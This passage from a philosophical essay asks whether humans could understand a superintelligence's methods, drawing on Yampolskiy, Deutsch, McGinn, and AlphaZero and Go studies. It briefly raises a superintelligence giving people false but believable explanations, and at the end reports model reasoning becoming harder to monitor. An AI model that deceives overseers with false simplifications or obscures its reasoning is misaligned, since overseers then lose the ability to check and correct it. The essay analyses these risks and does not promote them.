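- **Numbers of states.** A human mind has finitely many possible states, and some possible minds have more. Yampolskiy infers that people could never fully understand those minds. But understanding a thing doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. A mechanical counter with enough digits would have more states than a brain, and its workings would still be easy to understand.
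- **Classes of machine.** Simple kinds of automaton provably can't recognise some languages that more powerful kinds can. Yampolskiy says people would stand in a similar relation to a superintelligence in practice, but he allows that with infinite time they might belong to the same class. That makes the obstacle a shortage of time and memory, which is not cognitive closure.
- **Gödel's theorem.** Any consistent formal system of a certain kind leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He admits that the matching need not preserve what the decisions are about. A truth with no proof in a given system is also no easier for a machine confined to that system.

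The comparison with gaps in human ability doesn't prove that a superintelligence's methods would be closed to us. Yampolskiy notes that applicants to mathematical courses average 163 on the quantitative part of an American graduate admissions test, against 148 for applicants in history, and that adults tell a five-year-old a simplified story about where babies come from. He predicts a barrier at any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. But an IQ score ranks people against one another, and nobody has shown that concepts have minimum scores. The biology of reproduction isn't closed to the five-year-old, since she can learn it when she is older. Adults may have no comparable development ahead of them, but the example doesn't show whether they do.

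Yampolskiy's warning about deception doesn't depend on the claim that a superintelligence's methods would be closed to us. A system that understood its listeners well could give each of them a simple, believable and false explanation. People who couldn't follow the full account would have trouble telling a fair simplification from a lie.

### Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem

Yampolskiy also cites a theorem by the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth about halting problems, which ask whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. These can be very hard to solve. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. It will run forever if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

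*The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) states, roughly, that if an agent A can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of a program S, then A can correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems. An agent here is any function from natural numbers to natural numbers, so it can represent a person, a team or a machine, and it may make mistakes. To "correctly deduce" something is to prove it formally in a suitable system that includes ordinary arithmetic.

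The idea behind the proof is to build a program, which Charlesworth calls CheckMate, that does the opposite of whatever S predicts. CheckMate runs forever if S answers that it will stop, and stops if S answers that it will run forever. If S never answers, CheckMate waits forever. S therefore can't give the right answer, but an agent that knows how S will respond can. Charlesworth warns that this sketch is not rigorous, because it relies on an undefined notion of human proof. His theorem uses formal proofs instead.

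For superintelligence, the theorem implies that if a program correctly settled every halting problem that people could settle by proof, people could not correctly deduce the relevant facts about it. If they could, they could find a halting problem on which they did better than the program.

But people ordinarily need to know far less than that to understand a program. In Charlesworth's informal version, A must be able to prove, for every input, whether S gives a wrong answer. Anyone can fully understand, in the ordinary sense, a program that replies "it stops" to every halting problem. But to meet Charlesworth's condition, they would have to know every case in which that reply was wrong, which would mean settling every halting problem, including Goldbach's conjecture. The theorem also doesn't concern missing concepts, since a person who can't solve a halting problem may still understand the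 question. Charlesworth used the word "understand" when he first stated the theorem in 2006, but removed it in 2014 for clarity.

In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) proves a related theorem that for any agent, either no computer program can accurately simulate its responses, or there is a specific halting problem that the agent can't answer correctly. To apply this to human understanding, he adopts the computer scientist Donald Knuth's criterion that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. He concludes that no group of people could fully understand human thought, including their own.

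This limit concerns a group's understanding of a program that simulates the group itself. Charlesworth remarks that it might not be surprising if people couldn't understand a superior AI, but his theorem doesn't prove that they couldn't. The limit is also very narrow, because it guarantees only one question that the group can't answer in the required form. The group might still accept the true statement if someone presented it alone. It seems a group could fail on such a question and still understand a great deal about how a mind works.

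### McGinn on the limits of intelligence

McGinn, the philosopher who introduced cognitive closure, doubts that any mind could be far above ours. In *Limits of Intelligence*, he discusses the Organians, beings in a *Star Trek* episode who are supposed to be as far above humans as humans are above amoebas. He argues that intelligence can't go beyond what there is to understand, and that reality is limited, so intelligence must have a maximum. He compares reality to checkers, a game that people can get only so good at, and speculates that humans are about nine tenths of the way to the limit.

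If he is right, there is less room for methods that a superintelligence could grasp and people could not. But even if there is a maximum, we could be far below it, and the checkers example counts against him. The rules of checkers take a few minutes to learn, but researchers needed years of computer calculation to prove, in 2007, that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. McGinn also doubts that the Organians would be much better than people at chess, but computers already are.

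Even so, being better at games with known rules means being better at working out the consequences of those rules. If people already have most of the basic ideas they need, as McGinn thinks, a superintelligence could far surpass them by combining those ideas faster and at greater length. Its methods might be too long for anyone to follow and still not be closed to humans. But McGinn doesn't rule out closure, since he has no doubt that human problem-solving has limits of its own.

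McGinn expects any other intelligence to have limits too. Nagel's point about bats suggests one such limit, since reasoning can't make up for never having had a similar experience. McGinn isn't sure how far the argument extends, but if it is right, even the Organians might be unable to grasp the minds of lesser beings. A superintelligence that had never felt pain might know everything about nerves and still not know what its patients were feeling.

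## Weighing the case that humans can understand anything that can be explained

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, thinks people could understand any idea a superintelligence had. He holds that people are *universal explainers*, able to come to understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, no method is cognitively closed to humans, and the first premise of the worry about superintelligence is false.

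### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch sets out this view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees. In a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, Rees worries that some concepts crucial to understanding reality may be as far beyond us as Darwinism is beyond a monkey. Deutsch asks what our brains would lack. If they lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory would make up for, he thinks Rees is in effect claiming that part of the world has no explanation, which is little better than believing in the supernatural.

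His full argument has roughly these steps:

1. Given enough time and memory, a human brain can run any program that any computer can run.
2. All thinking is computation.
3. So a human brain can run any program that an artificial mind runs.
4. People can also create and understand explanations, and nothing limits which ones except time and memory.
5. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as an artificial mind has.
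6. So people can understand anything that an artificial mind can.

The first three steps concern computational universality, and the fourth adds explanatory universality. Deutsch told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, that computational universality is fairly uncontroversial among scientifically minded people but explanatory universality is "very controversial". He finds it just as compelling.

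Computational universality goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described simple imaginary machines that read and write symbols on a paper tape. Each machine follows a table of rules such as "if you are in state 3 and see a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 5". Turing proved that one of these machines could do the work of any other by reading that machine's table off its own tape and following it. He also conjectured that no other kind of machine could compute anything more. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow such a table too.

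But following a program is different from understanding it. For example, here is an old recipe for multiplying 13 by 12. Write the numbers side by side, then keep halving the first (ignoring remainders) and doubling the second until the first reaches 1:

| Halve | Double |
|---|---|
| 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 24 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 1 | 96 |

One way to multiply 13 by 12 is to write them side by side, then repeatedly halve the left number, dropping any remainder, and double the right until the left reaches 1. Crossing out every row with an even number on the left and adding up what remains on the right gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. A child could do this correctly for years without knowing why it works. It works because 13 is 1 + 4 + 8, and the remaining rows are one twelve, four twelves and eight twelves. Computational universality means that people can carry out any procedure of this kind, however long, but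 it doesn't follow that they could always understand the explanation.

Deutsch accepts the distinction. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview for the Dutch research organisation TNO, he says that a program that beats the world chess champion couldn't write a book about how it won, because it only followed rules. But in a shorter statement of his argument, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he goes straight from the fact that universal computers can emulate one another to the conclusion that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, which leaves out step 4. Someone who ran a superintelligence's program by hand would end up with its written plan, but might have no idea why the plan would work.

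### What supports the further claim

Deutsch's reply to Rees would support step 4 if the only things people couldn't understand were things with no explanation. McGinn denies this. He thinks consciousness has a natural explanation, but in concepts that humans can't form. Deutsch can call this a bad theory, but it doesn't imply that the world is inexplicable or involve anything supernatural.

Deutsch also relies on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people gain knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way. But two minds could both work this way and still differ in what they could guess. McGinn's Humean mind could propose theories about the pressure of a gas and reject the bad ones, but it would never think of molecules.

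Deutsch gives a further argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If mathematical insight depends on a special part of the brain, that part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job in a person who lacked it. This may well be true, but it concerns what people could become. Deutsch also tells Patel that an ape could in principle have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If a mind is open to whatever it could understand after such an operation, then apes are open to quantum mechanics, and the idea of closure no longer distinguishes anything. Deutsch would presumably answer that people already have the right program and apes don't. But step 4 was meant to settle whether the human program is general enough.

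Turing proved that a single universal machine can simulate any other Turing machine, but nobody has proved that humans can likewise understand anything that can be explained. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats this claim, called explanatory universality, as an open conjecture. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned. The paper compares the concepts a machine uses with those a human understands. Humans may lack some of the machine's concepts only because nobody has learned them yet (grandmasters have learned new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero). Others might be impossible to translate into human terms, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these *alien concepts*.

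Ayonrinde and Jaburi state a strong and a weak version of the optimistic conjecture. The strong version is that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of any intelligence in some suitable class, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. They do not argue for either version, and they leave it to others to define the class and "most". They think interpretability research needs at least the weak version. Someone assessing a superintelligence's plan might need more, since the plan could depend on the small part that nobody understood.

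### Patel's objections

Patel asked Deutsch how people could be universal explainers when they differ so much in what they learn. Patel cited a survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not, for example, add up a bank deposit slip, and he asked whether they could explain quantum computing.

Deutsch said they could. He accepts that brain damage can limit what someone learns, but thinks the cause in such a large group must be "software", meaning the ideas and interests people have acquired. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

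Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families still have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8, and that this suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that researchers can't control for everything. He suggested that adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some trait the twins share, and that the outcome might depend on how they treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. This reply is weak because nobody has identified the trait, and one could explain away almost any finding by supposing a similar unknown factor.

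Still, Deutsch can accept that people's brains differ greatly. Two computers may be able to run all the same programs even if one takes a thousand times as long, and a slow learner may likewise eventually understand everything a fast one does. To refute him, Patel would need to find healthy people who never understood something despite having as much time, help and motivation as they could use. A literacy survey doesn't identify such people. Because universality allows for differences in speed, Hall goes too far if he thinks, as the podcast episode *Universality and IQ* reports, that it implies everyone has an equal capacity to learn.

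Patel also challenged Deutsch with the example of a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tested it. If cats have limited creativity, human creativity might be limited too, only less so. Deutsch thinks the cat is running an inherited program, like a wolf that chases a rabbit through trees it has never seen. Whoever is right about cats, Deutsch's argument depends on a sharp line between beings that can explain anything and beings that can explain nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he accepts that intermediate levels are conceivable, and only "tentatively" assumes there are none.

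### Could people tell if they had a limit?

Science's past successes include only things that people can understand, so we would expect a long record of success whether humans were universal explainers or were closed to a great many things that had never occurred to them.

When Patel asked what could falsify Deutsch's view, Deutsch agreed that no experiment could, since it is a philosophical theory. But he thinks anyone who claims that something is impossible should explain why. Without an explanation, he said, he might as well claim that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Mathematicians have such explanations for some limits, such as the proof that no program can solve every halting problem. Deutsch points out that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could write it down and study its properties. They would understand the law but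 sometimes be unable to use it to make predictions.

This is a good reason not to believe someone who says a particular subject is closed to us but can't say why. It gives much less support to the claim that no subject is closed to us, which also needs an argument. Yampolskiy has no better evidence for the opposite assumption, that some ideas require more intelligence than any human has.

### Ten billion steps

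Deutsch allows for differences in speed and memory but calls them trivial, since people can write things down, live longer, or pass a task on to the next generation.

Suppose a superintelligence defends a plan with an argument of ten billion steps, each simple enough for a trained person to check in one second. One person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 1,400 years to check them all. A thousand people could split the work and finish in about 17 months. A computer that checked a million steps a second would take less than three hours.

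The readers would also make mistakes. If each of them misjudged one step in a million, they would misjudge about 10,000 steps in total. If a second team checked everything again, and its mistakes were independent of the first team's, the chance that both teams had misjudged any of the same steps would be only about 1 in 100.

Readers who already have every concept they need could check a ten-billion-step argument for a plan, given enough time or enough people. But checking the argument wouldn't necessarily tell anyone why the plan works. If a thousand readers divided the steps equally, each would see ten million and might know only that her own share was correct. To understand the plan, somebody would need a shorter account of how the parts fit together, and adding more readers doesn't produce one.

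If a problem is large enough, the time needed to work through it can also have the same practical effect as closure. With 10^20 steps, the computer that took three hours would need about three million years. Deutsch himself told Patel that people couldn't solve some route-planning problems within the age of the universe. He would say, correctly, that this doesn't limit the kinds of thing people can understand. But if somebody has to approve or reject a plan by Friday, it doesn't help that people could follow it with hardware they may have in a hundred years.

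### Extending the mind

Boudry and colleagues are similarly optimistic, but they don't assume that people are universal explainers. They build on Vlerick's point that people rarely think without tools. A *mind extension* is a tool, notation, metaphor or institution that lets people represent what an unaided brain cannot. A Geiger counter turns radiation into clicks people can hear, and mathematical models let scientists work out how the climate behaves, which nobody could do in their head. Other people also extend the mind, including those who have died but whose results are still in use.

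Metaphors help people get an intuitive grasp of a theory, and one metaphor can build on another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons in place of planets. The solar system had once been hard to make sense of too, and Newton explained it by imagining a cannon on top of a very high mountain. The faster the ball leaves the cannon, the farther away it lands, and if it is fast enough it keeps falling around the earth and never lands. A student who understands the cannonball can use it to understand orbits, and then use orbits as a first picture of the atom. (The picture is wrong in important ways, and physics students later learn why.)

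Boudry and colleagues also extend Vlerick's point about Kant and relativity by imagining alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that humans would never understand curved space-time because they evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. They would have been wrong, although human brains have hardly changed since. The same report about chimpanzees would have held up so far. The story shows that one can't infer a mind's limits from the environment it evolved in, but it leaves open whether humans have such limits.

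The main argument is that people can combine mind extensions, and that the possible combinations have no foreseeable end. With only 20 tools, there are more than a million ways to choose two or more of them. So Boudry and colleagues put the burden of proof on the defender of closure, who would have to rule out every possible combination of tools as well as each tool on its own.

But an endless supply of combinations needn't reach everything. You can add even numbers together forever without getting an odd one. A defender of closure could therefore meet the demand without listing every future tool, by finding a property, like evenness here, that every combination preserves. Pierre Wantzel did this for geometry in 1837, when he proved that some angles can't be divided into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler. He didn't need to try every construction, because he could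 describe exactly what kinds of length they produce, and dividing some angles this way requires a length of another kind.

McGinn's argument about consciousness takes roughly this form. He claims that however far people extend what they learn from their senses, they will only get concepts of things laid out in space. But nobody can describe the operations of human thought as exactly as Wantzel could describe those of a ruler and compass. McGinn attempted such a description with his CALM conjecture, which Boudry and colleagues say bears little relation to current cognitive science.

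They also accuse McGinn of a paradox. To know that consciousness will always be a mystery, he would have to know more about consciousness, the human mind, and why the two don't match than his own theory allows. This objection counts against anyone who claims that a particular subject is closed to human understanding. It has less force against the claim that a superintelligence would have some methods we couldn't understand, because that claim doesn't specify which methods.

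Who bears the burden of proof should also depend on the claim. If someone says that humans will never understand a method, Boudry and colleagues' demand is reasonable, and so far nobody has met it. But if a superintelligence proposes to release an engineered microbe next spring, and its supporters say we needn't worry because people can come to understand anything, the supporters should have to show that people can understand this plan before then. Boudry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can completely rule out an end to human inquiry, and they don't defend any claim about how long a new mind extension takes to arrive.

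### Understanding that no one person has

Boudry and colleagues think the scientific community can understand things that no single member understands, as with the discovery of the Higgs boson. They cite the philosopher Ronald Giere, who calls this "distributed cognition", and Dennett, who thinks the idea that understanding has to belong to individuals is only a prejudice.

Whether a group's knowledge counts as human understanding depends on how its members are connected. If every part of a thing has a specialist, and other people know how the parts fit together and whom to ask, the group can answer almost any question about why the thing works. It then seems perverse to deny that humans understand it. But a group can also have an expert on every part and nobody who understands the whole. One doctor may know all about nitrates, which relieve chest pain, and another all about Viagra. Each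 drug is safe enough for the right patient, but together they can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. If the doctors never talked, each could correctly approve one drug and the patient could still die. A plan with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might interact, so having 1,000 experts each approve one part would not be enough.

Cases where a machine holds part of the understanding are harder to judge. Deutsch likes to quote a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Einstein still gets the credit, because he decided what to write and could read it afterwards. Climate scientists are in a fairly similar position with their models. They can't do the calculations themselves, but they chose the equations and know what each one represents.

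The optimistic claim becomes trivial, though, if the mind extension is itself a superintelligence. People together with a superintelligence could understand whatever it understood, but only in the sense that a dog and a vet together understand vaccines, when only the vet does. Merging a person with the machine would not help much either, because the merged person might understand the plan perfectly and still be no more able than the machine to explain it to everyone else.

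So whether the machine's contribution extends people's understanding depends on what they can do with it. It does if they can question it, restate it in their own terms and use it to work out something new. If they can only accept it, they are in the position that Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to hearing a prophecy from an oracle. They may still have good reasons to believe it, such as the machine's record of being right or what they know about its training, but these are reasons to trust the source, which people could have without understanding anything about the plan.

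## Testing the claim on machines that already outplay people

Board games offer a way to test whether people can learn a method that surpasses them, because the best programs have been far ahead of every human for years. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* illustrates the gap in Go with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' scores. No human has ever been rated above 3,900, while Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. On the usual formula, the best human in history could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

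Game-playing programs that outplay people are superhuman only at games, so they are not superintelligences. But researchers can examine their internals, extract knowledge that people apparently lack, and try to teach it to an expert.

### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, did this with chess. AlphaZero, also from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is winning. Its search procedure then plays out possible continuations before the program chooses a move.

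Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues focused on. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that the network represents it as a vector, a list with one weight for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

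To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that its search had also considered. If AlphaZero preferred the first line because it had more of some quality, the score for that quality should be higher along it. So they looked for the simplest vector *v* that met this condition:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

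Here *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's lists of numbers at step *t* of the preferred line and the worse line, respectively. ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably because any solution better than all nearby ones is also the best overall.

Suppose the network used only three numbers per position. The preferred line gives (4, 2, 7) and then (5, 1, 8), and the worse line gives (4, 3, 5) and then (6, 1, 6). A vector with a weight of 1 on the third number and 0 on the others scores the preferred line 7 and 8, and the worse line 5 and 6. AlphaZero seems to choose lines where the third number is higher, whatever that number represents. For plans that work by preventing something, Schut and colleagues instead required the preferred line to score lower. They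 also compared each preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different moves, which made an accidental fit less likely.

Many of the vectors this procedure produces are useless because they represent ideas that every chess player knows or apply only to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move, hoping to find what the program had learned last. They then filtered the resulting vectors in two ways.

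The teachability filter used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For each concept, the researchers chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the student learned the concept more slowly. The filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

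The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. Schut and colleagues fed positions from both through the network and tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the patterns found in each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer fit, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left by the earlier filter. About 17 or 18 of every thousand vectors passed both filters.

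"Novel" here means missing from AlphaZero's network's representations of recorded human games. A grandmaster might know an idea that is rarely played, so passing the filter doesn't prove that nobody had thought of it.

### Four grandmasters go back to school

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculated continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

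| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One of the puzzles shows what they were learning. The grandmaster who tried it wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero instead moved the bishop two squares further, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The only difference was that Black's pawn had moved one square, which left Black's king slightly weaker. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that beginners learn to avoid. White comes out better after this sacrifice,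 but would lose if the pawn were still on its old square.

A reader who barely plays chess can follow that explanation, even though one of the best players in the world didn't find the move. So when a machine finds a method that people missed, we can't infer that the method is cognitively closed to them, meaning that they are unable to understand it. This is the study's most useful result for assessing claims about superintelligence.

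The scores are weaker evidence of understanding than this one explanation, because a player can pick the right move for the wrong reason. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, and they say any label they give a concept risks oversimplifying it. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they got a feel for something that nobody had stated. Physicists are in almost the opposite position with quantum mechanics, which they can state exactly but struggle to picture.

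The study is also limited by having only four subjects. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and list several things besides learning that might have affected the scores, such as differences in difficulty between the puzzles. The most serious is priming, since a grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange moves from AlphaZero might simply start looking for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could have tested this. The researchers made a similar comparison for the AI student but don't describe one for the grandmasters.

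They do report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, was statistically significant, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance might have moved the average) of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, and the usual calculation then gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be more than two and a half times that figure, so it is probably not a fluke of the puzzles chosen, though this doesn't rule out priming.

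### What happened to professional Go

Go provides evidence about far more people. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength became publicly available the next year. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game.

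They measured the quality of each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move they made and after the move it would have made. The less the player's move reduced that chance compared with KataGo's move, the better it was. By this measure, professional play improved little in the 66 years before AlphaGo and then improved sharply.

Players also became more adventurous. In each game, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move that produced a sequence never seen before in their records. After AlphaGo, this move started coming earlier, even though you would expect it to come later as the records fill up. These new moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, they averaged 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, and afterwards only about 0.09 points lower.

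The obvious suspicion is that professionals had memorised what the programs play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that people are copying them. Some of this surely happens. But Shin and colleagues found several signs that it can't be the whole explanation:

- Moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60 per cent of the total, improved too.
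- So did moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games have left every earlier game behind, so there is hardly anything to memorise.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

So professionals seem to have learned something they could apply in positions they had never studied. This is close to what Schut and colleagues wanted to see in their grandmasters, and the sample here is much larger.

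Comparing play before and after 2016 can't by itself prove that the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that helps test this. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access improved.

The learning also appears to have been limited. Bilalić and colleagues summarise another Go study, by Choi and others, in which the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in under two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The study covered nearly 750,000 moves, according to University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go*. The plateau could mean that people had absorbed everything they were able to, or just everything that was easy to pick up from watching a program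 that doesn't explain itself.

The evidence from elite chess is less clear. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions and conclude in their abstract that neural-network engines have not significantly affected the best players so far. But they write in their introduction that these players improved markedly when such engines arrived. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, but a different style does not necessarily mean better moves.

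### Moves that players use and can't explain

Professionals also use moves they don't understand. Carter says the top chess engines often play in a way "too far past the human frontier" to understand fully, but that grandmasters still study the engines' lines intensively. They trust the engines because the engines win. Carter gives no examples of such moves and no estimate of how common they are, so the claim rests on the general experience of chess players.

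Even if he is right, an unexplained move needn't depend on a concept that people lack. An engine may prefer a move because it finds a flaw in each alternative after searching millions of continuations. The analysis is then too long for a person to work through, as with the proof of the four-colour theorem.

Chess endgames are an extreme example. Programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to find the best move in every position with seven or fewer pieces, and one of the wins they found takes more than 500 moves. Even a grandmaster would struggle to explain the purpose of most of those moves. An enormous calculation may be the only reason for them, with no general idea behind it. In that case, even a superintelligence that played them perfectly would have no deeper reason to give.

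On the other hand, some engine moves may well depend on patterns that the engine detects and no human ever could. People's failure to explain a move doesn't show whether it depends on such a pattern. The AlphaZero study had a better method because it started from the program's internal representations, but its filters removed most of the evidence.

### The concepts that no grandmaster saw

Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6 per cent of vectors that failed the teachability filter to how they chose the student, which had to be a version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program. The discarded vectors could include ideas that earlier versions already had, quirks of a single position, and concepts too difficult to learn from a few examples. Nobody has sorted them, so the figure should not be read as the proportion of AlphaZero's concepts that are closed to people.

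The filter also measured what a machine could learn. The student was a version of AlphaZero from earlier in training, built in the same way, so a concept could pass easily and still be impossible for a human to learn. Nobody had checked beforehand that people could learn the 13 concepts, so the grandmasters faced a fairer test than the word "teachable" suggests. But the filter probably favoured concepts that a learner can pick up quickly from examples. If AlphaZero has any concepts that are closed to humans, they might well be among the hardest to teach to the earlier version too.

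The five concepts on which the grandmasters didn't improve can't be taken as signs of closure, because four puzzles are too few to tell. If the teaching worked equally well for every concept, and raised a player's chance of solving each puzzle from a quarter to a half (roughly the change in the totals), a player who tried four puzzles before and four after would still show no improvement about a third of the time by chance. We would then expect no improvement on four or five of the 13 concepts. So the results are what we would expect if the grandmasters had learned all 13 equally well, though they are also compatible with one or two of the concepts being beyond them.

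The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes an example of a player who failed to learn, and acknowledges that some concepts may be intrinsically hard for people. The method may also have missed other concepts, because it finds only those that the network represents as a simple weighted sum and looks for one concept behind each plan when there may be several.

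To study the remainder, researchers would start with discarded concepts that demonstrably help a strong program play better, which would exclude the quirks. They would then try to teach a random sample of these concepts to people, using different methods and giving them plenty of time and the chance to play out alternatives against the program. Schut and colleagues suggest letting people play out alternatives as an improvement. Concepts that nobody learned under those conditions would be the first real candidates for closure in a working machine. Until somebody does this, the chess evidence supports a claim about some superhuman methods, but no claim about what share of them people could learn.

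### Why chess is an easy case

Even a complete survey of AlphaZero's concepts might not settle much about a superintelligence, because chess leaves little room for the kind of closure McGinn had in mind. Every idea in chess concerns 32 pieces, 64 squares and a page of rules, all of which the grandmasters already knew. AlphaZero can combine these in ways nobody had thought of, but it can't add to them. Chess consists of elements that combine under laws, and McGinn's CALM conjecture is that people are built to understand subjects of this sort. He could therefore accept the whole study and object that it tested people only on such a subject.

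What AlphaZero learned also overlaps a good deal with what people know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the activity of its network, although it had never seen a human game. This is mildly encouraging, since it shows that a very different kind of learner can arrive at our concepts on its own. But both were trying to win the same small game, and it isn't clear that this would happen in biology or economics.

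Carter thinks that what holds for chess engines might not hold for a powerful scientific intelligence. A chess engine works within fixed rules, whereas a scientific intelligence could change the basic concepts that people use to describe the world. He calls the danger that AI-generated science will become incompatible with human understanding the "legibility problem", and he separates it from the question of what goes on inside a neural network.

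Carter argues by analogy and offers no measurements. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientific revolutions replace one conceptual framework with another that doesn't map neatly onto it. Germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics all did this, and scientists took a generation or more to adjust. Carter thinks AI systems could compress such a revolution into months or years. That is a good reason to expect people to fall behind. But people did learn all three theories, so the history is much better evidence that AI could outpace human understanding than that it could produce ideas people can never understand.

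Carter also expects AI systems to form research communities with their own conventions. His example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026. Users registered more than 2.5 million agents, and some of the agents stopped using English with one another. He concedes that their output was closer to slop than to science. A private language would make machine research opaque to people, but a translator could in principle fix that, and the ideas expressed in it might be ordinary.

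Carter goes too far when he says that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed". His own example of metformin counts against this, because doctors can prescribe it if they understand the action (which pill, how often) and the outcome (patients get better), even if they don't understand the method (how the drug works). His notion of legibility combines all three, and some of the institutions he worries about need much less of it than others. A pharmacist needs only the instructions, but knowing the method would greatly help a chemist who wants to design a better drug.

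As a remedy, Carter proposes building systems that explain AI-generated discoveries to researchers rather than make new ones. He expects this "translation layer" between human and machine science to become people's main access to the frontier of knowledge. The AlphaZero study, a small example of such translation, required a research team, a new mathematical method and hours of study by world champions to make partial progress on 13 ideas about a board game.

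Many newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, whereas AlphaZero could only show its moves. Written reasoning might make a model's actions easier to assess, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This is worrying for anyone who relies on reading it, though it isn't evidence of closure, because reasoning that skips steps or uses shorthand can be hard to monitor even when any competent engineer could follow the underlying method.

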